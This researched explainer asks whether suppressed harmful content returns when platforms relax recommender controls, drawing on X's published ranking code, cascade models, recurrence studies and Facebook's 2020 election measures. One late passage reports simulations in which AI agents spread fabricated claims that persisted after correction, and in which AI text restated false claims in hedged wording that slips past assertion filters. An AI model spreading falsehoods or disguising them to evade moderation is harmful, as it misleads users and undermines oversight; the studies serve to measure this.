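# Whether suppressed harmful content returns when recommender controls are relaxed

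## How feeds limit what spreads, and what counts as harm coming back

Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) limit harmful material mainly by taking it down or by leaving it up and showing it to fewer people. The second method works through the recommender, the software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees. Either kind of limit can end when a company changes its owner or policy, an emergency rule expires, a filter breaks, or the people behind the material move to a site that allows it. Whether the harm then returns is hard to answer, partly because "the harm came back" can mean several different things. The answer also depends a good deal on where in the feed the limit was applied.

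### How a feed is put together

X is the most convenient example because the company has published so much of its code. It released a first version in 2023, a large update in September 2025, a rewritten system in January 2026, and further code in May and August 2026. The release of 13 August added the working weights of the ranking formula and the code that filters posts, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). X's stated aim was to let people "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach" (quoted in Social Media Today, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, 2026). The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces the August code, with the help of AI, from a user's request to a finished feed.

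The system starts by gathering a few thousand candidate posts. One component, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those by accounts the user follows, which engineers call in-network posts. Another, Phoenix, finds out-of-network posts, which come from accounts the user doesn't follow. It represents the user and each post as learned lists of numbers and uses these to retrieve posts that seem a good match. The distinction matters a lot for moderation because X limits out-of-network posts more strictly.

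In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced a single post through the September 2025 code and found that the next step used fixed rules to discard duplicates, posts the user had already seen and posts more than 48 hours old. The August 2026 code replaces that single cutoff with separate age limits for several sources of posts.

A model then predicts how this user will react to each remaining post. X (2026) describes it as a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which the company adapted from xAI's model Grok. It makes about sixty predictions per post, including how likely the user is to like it, reply, copy the link, follow the author, mute or report, and how many seconds they will spend looking. The model passes on only these predictions and has no general measure of quality or relevance.

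The step after that is arithmetic. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is a prediction and each w its weight. In the August code a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234. Take an invented post for which the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 1-in-5,000 chance of a report, and ignore everything else. The like and the reply contribute 0.05 each, the report takes away about 0.047, and the score is roughly 0.053. If the predicted chance of a report rises to 1 in 2,000, the score drops below zero. The code then squeezes it into a narrow band just above zero, underneath every post whose score was not negative.

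The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, and the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. People who divided 234 by 0.5 were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports could still affect a post in other ways, such as through model training or a separate safety review.

The system then adjusts the ranking in several ways. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from followed accounts. The system can raise one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. It also spreads out similar posts. It then picks the top 50, runs a final check on whether each may appear, and shows 35. The engineers include 15 extra posts because they expect the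 check to remove some.

These numbers are likely to change before long. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute piece on the 2023 release, noted that platforms tend to change their weights frequently and that Twitter had already changed the published file once.

### Where each control acts

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) rank moderation tools by severity in *Audit of takedown delays across social media*. The mildest are warning labels, reminders to think about accuracy, and small obstacles to sharing. Measures that make a post harder to find or keep it out of recommendations are more severe, followed by removal, suspension and permanent bans. These tools act at different points in the feed, which affects what lifting them can restore.

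Removal acts before the first step, because a deleted post is no longer there to gather. On X, deleting a post can also remove the replies beneath it. Removal can't undo the views a post has already had. Truong and colleagues measured how long illegal posts stayed up on five platforms in 2024 and put those delays into a simulation of about 10,000 accounts. Removal within hours cut the spread sharply, but after more than a couple of weeks, the typical delay on most of the platforms, it made almost no difference. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, but it is hard to dispute that faster removal limits spread more. Ending a slow removal policy may therefore have little effect, because the policy was preventing little of the spread.

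Demotion leaves a post up but has the recommender show it to fewer people. The obvious way to do this is to lower the post's score, but the same cut in score can have very different effects on views. A post that scores far above its rivals can lose a quarter of its score and keep its place, while a post ranked 50th can drop out of the feed after a tiny cut. So a demotion that a company describes as "50%" need not halve the post's views.

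Exclusion from recommendations is the strictest form of demotion, and on X it happens mostly in the last check after ranking, which can show a post, put it behind a warning, or drop it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found two sets of rules, and the set for authors the user follows has 26 fewer checks. The reason is that a spam filter that catches nearly all spam will also catch some innocent posts, and the user loses less when a hidden post comes from a stranger than when it comes from someone they follow. A post can therefore disappear for people who don't follow its author while every follower still sees it. The August code also contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which takes certain posts out of recommendations and treats followed authors differently. Lifting this kind of exclusion lets the post reach non-followers again, but followers never lost access to it and may have been sharing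 it the whole time.

Limits on resharing make it harder for content to pass from one audience to the next. A platform can cap how often users may forward something, or show them an extra screen before they share it. Facebook's break-glass measures, its temporary emergency limits around the 2020 US election, included a "virality circuit breaker" of this general type. X's 75% factor on reposts has a similar effect, but it is part of ordinary ranking and also applies to harmless reposts.

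Penalizing an account also limits its future posts. In 2020, Facebook reduced the visibility of all new posts from Pages (public profiles with no limit on followers) that had received two misinformation "strikes" in 90 days, and from Groups that had received three. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) found in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* that misinformation travelled instead through long chains of ordinary users, with a small number of very active people responsible for much of the spread. They think this was probably because the policy was aimed mainly at Pages and Groups. People can also get around account penalties by opening new accounts. On X, a banned author who starts again with no followers would presumably qualify for the boost the feed gives to little-seen newcomers, unless another check catches the account first.

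Outsiders can verify more of this than they could before August 2026, but less than the word "open-source" suggests. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where X's running code in the 2025 release depended on something the release did not contain. All 30 ranking weights were zero because X set the real values elsewhere. The release included the names of safety labels such as "DoNotAmplify" but not the conditions that trigger them. The August 2026 release filled in the weights. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that it also covers the filters for posts that may break X's rules, and that users with at least ten posts in the past month can download a file on how the system has treated them. Social Media Today reported that X first tested this tool on a random group of accounts at least a year old.

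Even so, the file may not tell a user everything. In *Demoted, but not labelled*, a pseudonymous blogger, onyxdigital, read the part of the August code that handles coordinated reply spam and found a class of accounts that X can demote without attaching the label that the tool displays. The code also omits the instructions to the language model that judges such replies. This is one person's reading of a small part of the code and a weak source by itself, but it fits Bekavac and Mayer's more general point that outsiders cannot confirm that published code is the code a company runs.

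### Rebound, displacement and recurrence

A rebound is a rise in the reach of suppressed content on the same platform after a control is lifted or fails. For example, a platform demotes videos that promote a fake cure, then stops a year later, and views of such videos go up. Feeds favour fresh material, so a post that was demoted a year ago is unlikely to spread again, but new posts like it might. "Suppressed content" therefore has to include new posts that make the same claim or come from the same accounts.

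If the makers of the videos had meanwhile taken their audience to another site, that would be displacement. It can begin while the control is still fully in force, and the control often causes it. Displacement also complicates any claim of success, because a platform's own figures can show a real fall in harmful views while the same people watch the same videos somewhere the platform doesn't measure. The move may be partial or temporary, since some of the audience may stay behind and links from the new site may bring some of the material back.

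Recurrence is the return of a post or rumour after a quiet period, with no change in the rules. For example, people may share an old photograph again when a news event makes it seem relevant. Studies of rebounds have to account for this background rate. If a rumour returns every autumn anyway, its return in the autumn after a platform relaxed its rules is very weak evidence that the change had an effect.

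### Posts, views, prevalence and engagement

Studies of these events count different things, and quite a few apparent contradictions between them come down to that.

The simplest measure is the number of posts produced. Researchers can often collect public posts without the platform's cooperation. But a post that nobody sees does little harm. A recommender can change who sees what without changing the number of posts, so even a fully effective demotion could leave this count unchanged.

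Views measure exposure more closely than shares do, because most users look at posts but rarely write or share any. Reach can mean the number of times a post is seen or the number of people who see it. Researchers should state which they mean, since the same user may see a post repeatedly. Very few people outside the platforms have data on views, but González-Bailón and colleagues obtained them through a collaboration with Meta, Facebook's parent company. Their data covered roughly one billion posts that US adults shared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. They argue that earlier research, which could follow only shares, probably underestimated the reach of material that many people saw but few shared.

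Prevalence is the share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content. Companies like it because it adjusts for the size of the platform, but that adjustment can hide growth in the number of harmful views. If 10 million of 10 billion views are of rule-breaking content, prevalence is 0.1%. If all viewing doubles, rule-breaking views rise to 20 million, but prevalence is still 0.1%. A bigger problem is that prevalence depends on the platform's current rules. A platform that drops a rule stops counting the content it used to forbid, so prevalence can fall just as that content begins to spread more freely. Comparing the periods before and after such a change requires applying the old definition to both. Researchers also define the term differently. Truong and colleagues use "prevalence" for the average fraction of illegal posts in users' feeds, whether or not anyone looks at them.

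Engagement, which includes likes, replies, shares and clicks, is easy to collect but a poor substitute for the other measures. Engagement with a demoted topic may rise because more people see it, or because the same number see it and are angrier. Engagement also does not show what people want. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a Stanford-led study found that X's recommender treats outrage as interest. Ranking formulas built on predicted reactions will tend to make this error, as will researchers who use reactions to measure demand.

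### An illustrative cascade

A cascade is the chain of reshares that starts from one post. Its growth depends mostly on its reproduction number, the average number of new shares that each share causes. Epidemiologists use the same idea for infections. The figures in this example are invented.

If 50 people see each share and 3% of them reshare, the reproduction number is 50 × 0.03 = 1.5, so each round of sharing is on average 50% larger than the last. The tenth round after the first share adds about 58 shares, bringing the total to about 171 shares and 8,500 views.

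Now the platform demotes the post and halves the views. Each share reaches 25 people, the reproduction number falls to 0.75, and every round is smaller than the last. The expected total, counting the first share, is

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

The second cascade therefore ends after about four shares and 100 views. Halving the views per share cuts total views by nearly 99% within those ten rounds, and the gap would keep widening if the first cascade continued.

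A cascade keeps growing only if its reproduction number is above 1. A control that cuts views by 30% leaves that number at 1.05, so the cascade still grows, but slowly. A 40% cut leaves it at 0.9, and a single share leads to about ten shares in total. A modest difference in a control's strength can therefore decide whether it works, and a modest relaxation can undo it. This is the best theoretical argument for expecting rebounds.

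Lifting the control restores the 50 views per share, and hence the average of 1.5 further shares, but the post can return only if some copies survive or somebody makes new ones. Demotion leaves copies in place, whereas removal mostly doesn't. The number of copies matters because small cascades often die out by chance. With 50 viewers who each have a 3% chance of resharing, 22% of shares lead to no further shares, and about two in five cascades that begin from one share die out even though the average is 1.5. A single surviving copy therefore has roughly a 59% chance of setting off sustained growth. With five independent copies, the chance that at least one does so is about 99%.

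A return also depends on people still being there to share the content. If the most committed sharers left during the quiet period and the reshare rate fell from 3% to 1.8%, then restoring all 50 views gives a reproduction number of 0.9, and the cascade dwindles as if the control were still on. The remaining audience may also have lost interest or already seen the claim. But a control that angered its targets might have left a smaller group that shares more eagerly. Finding out which of these happens requires evidence from actual cases, because arithmetic alone is not enough.

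A reproduction number averaged over ordinary users and large Pages describes neither very well. On Facebook in 2020, an ordinary user could have at most 5,000 friends, while CNN's Page, as González-Bailón and colleagues mention, has around 40 million followers. Letting one very large account back onto a platform may produce a great many views with little resharing, while relaxing a limit on resharing among small accounts could produce large cascades with relatively few views.

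### Whether lifting the control caused the rise

If a control ends in March and views of the suppressed material are up by 60% in April, the end of the control may not be the cause. An election may have begun in April, or the platform may have changed its owner, staff and ranking model in the same month. Users may have heard about the new policy and tested it, which would be an effect of the announcement and could fade. Controls also tend to begin and end at unusual moments. Companies introduce them when harm is at a peak, and peaks usually subside even without intervention, so people may credit the control with a fall that would have happened anyway. González-Bailón and colleagues are careful to write that drops in misinformation "coincide" with periods of heavy moderation.

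What is missing is the April that would have happened if the control had stayed. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can sometimes estimate it from a group that the change did not touch. This is difference-in-differences. They take the change in the affected group and subtract the change in the unaffected one. Suppose a platform stops demoting one topic and leaves its treatment of a similar topic alone, with these invented figures for daily views:

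| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic whose demotion ended | 100,000 | 160,000 | +60,000 |
| Comparison topic | 80,000 | 120,000 | +40,000 |

The estimate is 60,000 − 40,000 = 20,000 extra views a day. Two thirds of the rise would have happened anyway, assuming both topics would have moved in parallel without the change. This is the method's main assumption, and researchers can't prove it. They can check whether the two topics moved together for a long time before the change, and a study that doesn't show this check deserves suspicion.

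Growing "in parallel" can mean growing by the same number of views or by the same percentage. The comparison topic grew by 40,000 views, or 50%. If both topics would have grown by the same percentage without any change in policy, the first would have reached 150,000, and the effect is 10,000 views a day, half the earlier estimate. Both calculations are legitimate. The choice between them should depend on how the topics behaved in the past, and it can matter more than the sophisticated statistics that come afterwards.

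X's feed has 35 places, so a post that comes back pushes another one out. If some of the displaced posts belong to the comparison topic, that topic gets fewer views than it otherwise would have, and the method overstates the rebound. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a comparison that competes less directly for the same places, such as the same topic in a country where the old rule still applies. But many companies lift a control for everyone at once, which leaves no such country. Researchers then fall back on other platforms, other topics, or sock-puppet audits, in which they create test accounts and record what the recommender offers them.

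## Images and rumours that resurface with no change in the rules

Popular posts often resurface on their own, though the most detailed estimate of how often is ten years old. In *Do Cascades Recur?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2016) followed public images and videos on Facebook through 2014. Of the popular images that began spreading that year, 40% had more than one burst of sharing.

### How the Facebook study counted a return

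The researchers started with the 200,000 most reshared public images uploaded in March 2014 and used a neural network to pick out those with text printed over the picture. An image with a built-in caption usually keeps the same message, while a plain photograph can illustrate quite different claims at different times.

People often save an image and upload it afresh, and Facebook treats the upload as a new post with no link to the old one. Counting reshares of a single upload would therefore miss many returns. To get round this, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to group near-identical images, including copies that differed in size, borders or compression. They then looked at the 100 most reshared copies in each of 100 random groups. In 94 groups all the copies were near-identical, and most of the other groups contained the same picture with different text. The final data covered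 105 million uploads in about 76,000 groups, with 5.2 billion reshares between them. (From here on, an "image" means a whole group and a "copy" means one upload.)

An image recurred if its daily reshares had two or more peaks. A day counted as a peak if it met these conditions:

- It had at least 10 reshares, and at least twice the image's daily average.
- No other day within a week on either side had more.
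- Between one peak and the next, daily reshares fell below half the height of the smaller peak.

This definition is fairly loose. Two peaks eight days apart could qualify even if people kept sharing the image at 40% of its peak rate in between, which most people wouldn't call a return. In practice, sharing usually fell much further, often to nothing, and stricter definitions gave similar patterns. Over 30% of the recurring images resurfaced only after a month or more. That is roughly one in eight of all the popular images that began in 2014, and it is probably a better baseline for judging a control that lasted months.

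Including images that were already circulating before 2014 raises the study's recurrence rate from 40% to 59%, presumably because many of them are long-lived. For videos that began in 2014, the rate was 30%. Once an image had come back, its chance of returning again rose to 60%, although second bursts were mostly much smaller than first ones; the median was 28% of the first burst's size.

If a platform unblocked 100 popular images and 40 of them spread again within the year, that would be about the number to expect from the Facebook figures even if nobody had ever blocked them. The comparison is rough because the researchers left out deleted images and deleted accounts. Their 40% describes popular images that stayed up, most of them presumably harmless, and harmful images may return more or less often.

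Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict recurrence from the first burst alone. Given one image that recurred and one that didn't, it picked the recurring one 89% of the time. It did far worse at predicting whether the gap between bursts would be longer or shorter than two weeks, scoring 58% where guessing would score 50%. Researchers studying rebounds can therefore estimate which posts were likely to return anyway, but a before-and-after comparison depends on when the posts return, which is close to unpredictable.

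### Why the biggest hits return less often

Images that recurred had larger first bursts than those that didn't, averaging about 15,500 reshares compared with 6,100. But recurrence was most common among images whose first burst had around 100,000 reshares, and less common above that. The "moderately popular" images that recur most are therefore still very popular by ordinary standards.

The likely explanation is that an image with little appeal never spreads far, while one with enormous appeal reaches most of its potential sharers the first time. An image somewhere in between spreads through some parts of the network and fades before it reaches others, where a later copy can start spreading again. Consistent with this, only 28% of the people whose friends or Pages shared an image in its second burst had also had the chance to see it in the first, and that percentage tended to be higher when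 the first burst was larger. In 13% of cases, most sharers in the first burst came from one country and most in the second came from another.

The researchers then simulated the process on the real friendship network of a country with about 1.4 million users. They released 50 copies of an image at different times and varied how likely people were to pass it on. Moderately contagious images came back repeatedly, while highly contagious ones spread in a single huge burst. When the researchers reset everyone's resistance after that burst, as if nobody had seen the image, the highly contagious images had two peaks on average instead of one. The simulation assumes that copies arrive independently, which is not quite true of Facebook, but it shows that resistance among people who have already seen an image is enough to produce the pattern.

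If this is right, content may return more strongly after a control ends than it does when it resurfaces naturally. Suppose an image has a reproduction number of 1.5 in a fresh audience. If 60% of its potential sharers have already seen it and won't share it again, the number drops to about 0.6 and a new copy soon stops spreading. But if a control stopped the first burst when only 10% had seen it, the number for a new copy starts at about 1.35 and sharing can grow. An effective control therefore leaves more people who might still share the material, at least until they lose interest for other reasons. This is an inference from the model, and the Facebook data can't test it because they exclude deleted images.

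Multiple copies make a return more likely. Recurring images had 2,277 copies on average, while images that did not recur had 93, and new copies tended to appear when resharing rose. This is partly because people copy popular images. But even among images with similar numbers of copies in their first burst, the ones that later recurred had started out larger and lasted longer. An image can also return without a new copy, as 18% of the 100,000 most reshared individual copies recurred.

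The researchers could trace 75% of new copies to a friend or Page on Facebook that had already shared another copy. Copies posted by Pages drew a disproportionate share of the reshares in second bursts, over 70%. Pages uploaded a new copy about half the time when they spread a recurring image, compared with 2% for ordinary users. González-Bailón and colleagues found that ordinary users played a much larger part in spreading misinformation in 2020, but by then Facebook was penalizing Pages that posted it.

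### Reworded rumours and the effect of debunking

Image matching can cope with a new border or a smaller file, but a rumour can also come back in different words. In *Rumor Cascades*, Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied text that Facebook users copied and pasted into status updates between 2009 and 2011, before the site had a "Share" button. One message promised money to anyone who passed it on, because the month had five Fridays, five Saturdays and five Sundays, which supposedly happened only once every 823 years. Such months actually occur about once a year. A version about October circulated in 2010, when the part about the weekdays was true. It flared up again in January 2011, when it was out of date, and seems to have set off a version about July that kept the false claim about 823 years.

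During the long lulls, almost nobody posted the message, but it never disappeared. A platform that saw so few posts might reasonably have concluded that the rumour was finished.

Corrections spread much less widely. Users posted 12.7 million copies of a rumour that Facebook was about to charge for accounts, but only about 5,000 copies of earnest messages explaining the hoax. The three most popular parodies reached 8.6 million copies, no doubt partly because they were funny.

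The researchers also studied what happened when somebody replied to a rumour with a link to Snopes, a fact-checking website. They used such comments to find 16,672 photo cascades from the summer of 2013, with 62 million shares in total. People who had reshared a false rumour were 4.4 times as likely to delete it if they received a link. Resharing of the posts that stayed up dipped briefly, but the links had little lasting effect. 52% of the reshares from these false posts came after the first link.

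Stopping the whole cascade was even harder, because most of its branches never received a correction. A false claim about how to detect two-way mirrors was shared about 140,000 times and drew 1,346 comments with a Snopes link, and deleting one share does not remove the others. The deletion figure also needs some caution, because the links were not assigned at random. Friggeri and colleagues removed some of the bias by comparing posts about the same rumour, but people whose friends correct them may differ from people whose friends don't.

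### Whether false claims return more often than true ones

A 2018 study by Shin and colleagues followed 17 political rumours on Twitter around the 2012 US election. Of the 13 false rumours, 11 came back, while none of the four true ones did. If this pattern held more generally, repeated returns might help platforms identify false rumours. However, Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter*, point out that the sample is small and selective, mostly about Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Four true rumours are too few to show that true rumours don't return.

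Their own study covered 123 stories and 1.9 million tweets from 2016 to 2022. They used the same peak-finding method, which required each peak to reach at least 10% of the story's highest day and to fall at least a week from any other. Just over half of the stories had more than one peak. Stories that fact-checkers rated as partly true or partly false returned more often than clear-cut ones. The effect of falsehood was weaker and disappeared in several of the checks. Neither factor helps much in predicting which stories will return, because the best model explained less than 7% of the variation between stories.

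More recently, Rushing, Anderson and colleagues (2026) also found that debunked claims resurface. In *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness*, they collected 50 YouTube videos on each of 37 topics, including 19 debunked claims. They divided each topic's history into 90-day windows and counted a return when activity resumed after at least two quiet windows. All 19 debunked claims returned at least twice, and the claim that fluoride poisons drinking water returned 13 times. But other topics also returned, including the Super Bowl halftime show (eight times) and solar eclipses (seven times), and the two groups overlapped heavily on the other measures too.

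The exact counts deserve less weight than that comparison. The fluoride videos span nearly 20 years, or about 80 windows, so with only 50 videos at least 30 windows must be empty. Some of the "dormant" periods may just be gaps in the sample. In a separate check on daily Wikipedia page views, though, the returns that Rushing and colleagues identified coincided with real bursts of attention far more often than chance would predict.

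These studies suggest that recurrence is more common when the unit counted is broader. It was 18% for single copies on Facebook, 40% for images with all their copies, about half for stories on Twitter, and 100% for the debunked topics on YouTube. The platforms and definitions differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a broad topic can come back in many more ways than a single file can. A report that a "narrative" returned after a policy change is therefore much weaker evidence than a report that a particular image did.

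*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides an apparent counterexample. It compared 4,298 claims that fact-checkers reviewed in 2023 with 5,090 from 2024. Depending on the topic, only 1% to 5% of the 2024 claims had even a modest overlap in wording with any claim from the year before. The formats were much more stable. For example, claims that a picture or video shows some event made up 12.3% of the total in 2023 and 14.9% in 2024. The method would miss a claim that came back in different words, and fact-checkers have little reason to review the same claim twice, so the archive probably understates how often old claims recirculate. Still, the comparison suggests that much of what looks like an old rumour returning is a new claim in a familiar format.

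Language models make rewording easy, and two simulations give some idea of what might follow. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), AI agents talked to each other and searched a shared set of web pages, which one agent seeded with fabrications. Other agents could keep believing the false claims after the fabricator withdrew, and corrections reduced these beliefs without eliminating them. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) reports that recirculated AI text contained more complete false claims but endorsed them less openly, and that some reappeared in cautious or attributed language. A filter designed to detect direct assertions could easily miss a claim attributed to "some people". Both experiments tested models, and human users may well behave differently.

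### Blocking one copy and leaving the others

If a platform blocks only the copy that drove the last burst of sharing, a different copy will usually drive the next one. On Facebook in 2014, the most reshared copy in a burst had also been the most reshared in an earlier burst only 22% of the time. In the invented cascade from the previous section, blocking one of five surviving copies lowers the chance of renewed growth only from about 99% to about 97%.

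Blocking the leading copy during the first burst does more, because among images that later recurred, that copy accounted for 72% of the burst's reshares. But it also leaves many people who haven't seen the image, and other copies can still reach them, so blocking may delay the spread rather than reduce it. Only 6% of copies ever had 10 reshares in a day, so a platform wouldn't need to catch every copy, but it would need to identify in advance which ones will spread widely. Matching re-uploaded files solves part of this problem but does little about a rewritten rumour.

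New copies may also matter more today than in 2014, because a new upload is not subject to the age limits that a feed like X's places on old posts.

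## Facebook's emergency election measures and their withdrawal

Between October 2020 and April 2021, Facebook turned on a large set of controls, turned most of them off, then turned some back on and off again. This is the closest thing to a public record of what happens when a platform relaxes its recommender, because researchers working with Meta could count views as well as shares. The record is messy because Facebook changed many controls within days of each other, usually in response to events, and never published the dates.

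González-Bailón and colleagues assembled a timeline from a leaked congressional staff memo, BuzzFeed's reporting and Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code*. They asked Meta for more detail, but the company refused, saying the measures might work less well in future if people knew how they operated.

### What the 63 measures did

Facebook's civic integrity team, which worked on protecting elections, prepared 63 emergency "break-glass" measures (Horwitz counts 64). Some changed the ranking of posts, some limited what Facebook recommended, and others slowed down groups. The "virality circuit breaker" held back only links to new or unfamiliar websites that might contain misinformation. Facebook introduced it on 9 October and two weeks later lowered its trigger threshold to a quarter of the original level.

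Another measure, "proportional demotion", used classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. If a classifier estimated a 5% chance that a post incited violence, the recommender demoted the post by 5%. This let Facebook act on suspicions too weak to justify removal.

These are the dates for some of the main measures:

| Measure | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
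| Circuit breaker for links to unfamiliar sites | 9 Oct – 10 Dec | No relaunch recorded |
| No ranking boost for posts from groups that Facebook would not recommend | 20 Oct – 7 Dec | 6 Jan – 5 Apr |
| Proportional demotion of likely incitement | 26 Oct – 3 Dec | 6 Jan – late Jan |
| Demotion of posts with keywords about voter fraud | 5 – 30 Nov | 6 – 30 Jan, for two specific claims |
| Demotion of users who repeatedly posted false content | 5 Nov – 3 Dec | 14 – 29 Jan |
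| Demotion of low-quality news publishers and a boost for high-quality ones | 7 Nov – 10 Dec | 13 Jan – 16 Feb |

Facebook rolled back at least 34 of the 63 emergency measures. It kept a few permanently, including a rule that a group had to be three weeks old before Facebook recommended it. It also kept demoting probable hate speech, but raised the threshold from posts its classifier rated at least 50% likely to be hate speech to those it rated at least 70% likely. The withdrawal was therefore a partial loosening over about two weeks.

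People also tried hard to get round the measures. On 4 November, the day after the election, activists created the first Facebook group for Stop the Steal, the movement that falsely claimed Donald Trump had won. It had more than 360,000 members by the next day, when Facebook removed it. The removal did little to stop the movement on Facebook, because copycat groups grew so fast that at one point they made up nearly all of the site's fastest-growing political groups.

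### Who decided to end them

By early December, Facebook's metrics for violence and incitement had returned to their pre-election levels, and the company set 8 December as its target date for rolling the measures back. Staff argued over individual measures and extended some of those aimed at incitement several times. On 8 December an employee noticed that three measures, including a freeze on comments in groups with a lot of hateful speech, had been turned off too early by mistake. The company left them off because the error was "not likely to be obvious".

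The public record doesn't name a single person who ordered the rollback. The clearest instruction from the top was about monitoring. Horwitz reports that Molly Cutler, an executive, gathered about fifteen colleagues shortly after the Associated Press called the election for Joe Biden on 7 November. Citing orders from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, she told them to stop tracking attempts to delegitimize the result. On 2 December Facebook announced that it would split up the civic integrity team. The next day its leaders discussed a request from Senator Richard Blumenthal to keep the protections in place until Georgia's runoff elections on 5 January. They held that the measures were for national events that might overwhelm the company's normal processes, and that a state election didn't qualify.

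People who have studied the episode disagree about why Facebook withdrew the measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point to Facebook employees who said the company gave up the safeguards for growth. Congressional investigators put more weight on fear of angering Republican politicians. The two motives are compatible, because slowing resharing reduces engagement and demoting false claims of fraud was bound to affect one side's supporters more. Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation* says Facebook implemented many of the measures effectively before the election, and that the trouble came afterwards, when theories denying the result spread through groups.

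Whatever Facebook's motive, its stated reason for withdrawing the measures, that the metrics had come down, was weak. They had come down while the measures were in force, so they couldn't show what would happen without them. Facebook may have had a way to find out, because it turned several measures down in steps, for instance to 75% on 1 December, 50% on 3 December and 25% on 8 December. It is unclear from the public record whether those percentages referred to the share of users still covered or to the strength of the demotion. Only in the first case could staff have compared covered and uncovered users before going further.

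On 6 January 2021, Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Biden's win. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* (2021) describes engineers racing to adjust the site's internal controls during the attack. Facebook began restoring the old measures that day.

### What happened to views and cascades

González-Bailón and colleagues divided July 2020 through January 2021 into four periods, according to how heavily Facebook was intervening. Privacy rules limited their detailed data to cascades with at least 100 reshares. These large cascades made up 1.2% of the roughly one billion reshared posts but received 54.5% of the views. About 114,000 of them counted as misinformation because outside fact-checkers had rated the post, or one matching it, false.

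At the start of July, large misinformation cascades drew about 50 million views a day. Daily views fell steadily to almost zero just before election day, 3 November. They jumped the day after the election, fell to very low levels in the second half of November, and rose again as Facebook withdrew the measures. In early to mid December, the number of large misinformation cascades grew about tenfold.

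The first fall is weaker evidence for the emergency measures than it looks, because it began in July and the measures only began in October. The researchers think moderation was probably getting stricter throughout those months and that the emergency measures sped this up. They also note signs of important changes that Facebook never documented. The jump after the election also casts doubt on how well the measures worked, since most of them were already in place. Either they were poorly suited to the false claims then circulating, or enforcement couldn't keep up with the volume.

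That leaves December as the main evidence of a rebound. The average number of reshares per large cascade changed as follows:

| Period | Intervention | Misinformation | Political posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July – 8 October | Low | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| 9 October – 10 December | High | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| 11 – 31 December | Low | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| January | High | 534 | 645 | 798 |

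Misinformation cascades shrank by 36% when the emergency measures began and recovered just over a quarter of that loss when they ended. Political cascades shrank in December, so a rough difference-in-differences with political posts as the comparison group makes the December effect larger. Misinformation gained 77 reshares per cascade while political posts lost 91, a difference of 168. The same calculation gives −214 for October and −100 for January. All three differences have the sign one would expect if the controls worked.

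The sizes deserve little weight, though, because several of the measures also applied to political posts and the disputed election may have affected the two kinds of post differently.

The averages also leave out every cascade with fewer than 100 reshares. If a control shrinks a cascade from 150 reshares to 80, that cascade drops out of the data instead of lowering the average. The number of cascades that reach 100 reshares is therefore more informative. It rose about tenfold in December, while their average size rose by only 16%. Ending a control that had kept many posts below 100 reshares would produce this pattern, but so would a surge in new false posts.

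González-Bailón and colleagues call their study descriptive for several reasons. They had no measure of how much misinformation people were producing or looking for, and no full list of what Facebook changed. Facebook introduced the measures in response to events, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Nobody could have randomly assigned the measures to whole platforms. The definition of misinformation is also tied to the controls, because a "false" rating both put a post in the data and led Facebook to demote it.

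Their case for a real effect rests on timing. Interest in politics should rise before an election and fall in December, but views fell before the election and rose in December. The December part of the argument is weaker, because Stop the Steal was growing in December 2020 and its supporters held a large rally in Washington on the 12th. But Trump didn't call for a protest on 6 January until 19 December, after the sharpest rise had begun. The withdrawal of the measures probably contributed to the rise, but the data can't show how much.

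The January data provide limited evidence about the effect of the measures. The researchers start their last high-intervention period on 1 January, but Facebook only began relaunching measures on 6 January, and misinformation's share of large cascades spiked between those dates. Facebook also suspended Trump that week, and Twitter's mass removals of accounts may have reduced the supply of false claims on other platforms. The data end on 1 February, which cuts off cascades that were still growing and excludes most of what followed the second withdrawal.

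### The gap between Pages and users

Facebook's standing policy on repeated misinformation targeted Pages and Groups, but individual users started 89% of the large misinformation cascades. The researchers approximated the policy by marking Pages, Groups and web domains with at least two false ratings as "untrustworthy". Only about 16,000 of the 114,000 misinformation cascades came from these sources, and users started 3% of those 16,000. Most posts by users contain no link, so a system that monitors Pages, Groups and domains will miss them.

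The median misinformation cascade ran through 11 successive rounds of resharing, compared with five for large cascades in general, but its widest round had only 53 reshares, compared with 125. When Pages did post misinformation, 10.6% of the resulting large cascades reached 100,000 views, compared with 2.7% of the large misinformation cascades that users started.

The researchers doubt that people who share misinformation simply prefer to share it with friends, since earlier studies describe the most active sharers as keen to reach as many people as possible. But they admit that their evidence is weaker here than for the emergency measures, because the policy on Pages and Groups did not change during the period their data covers.

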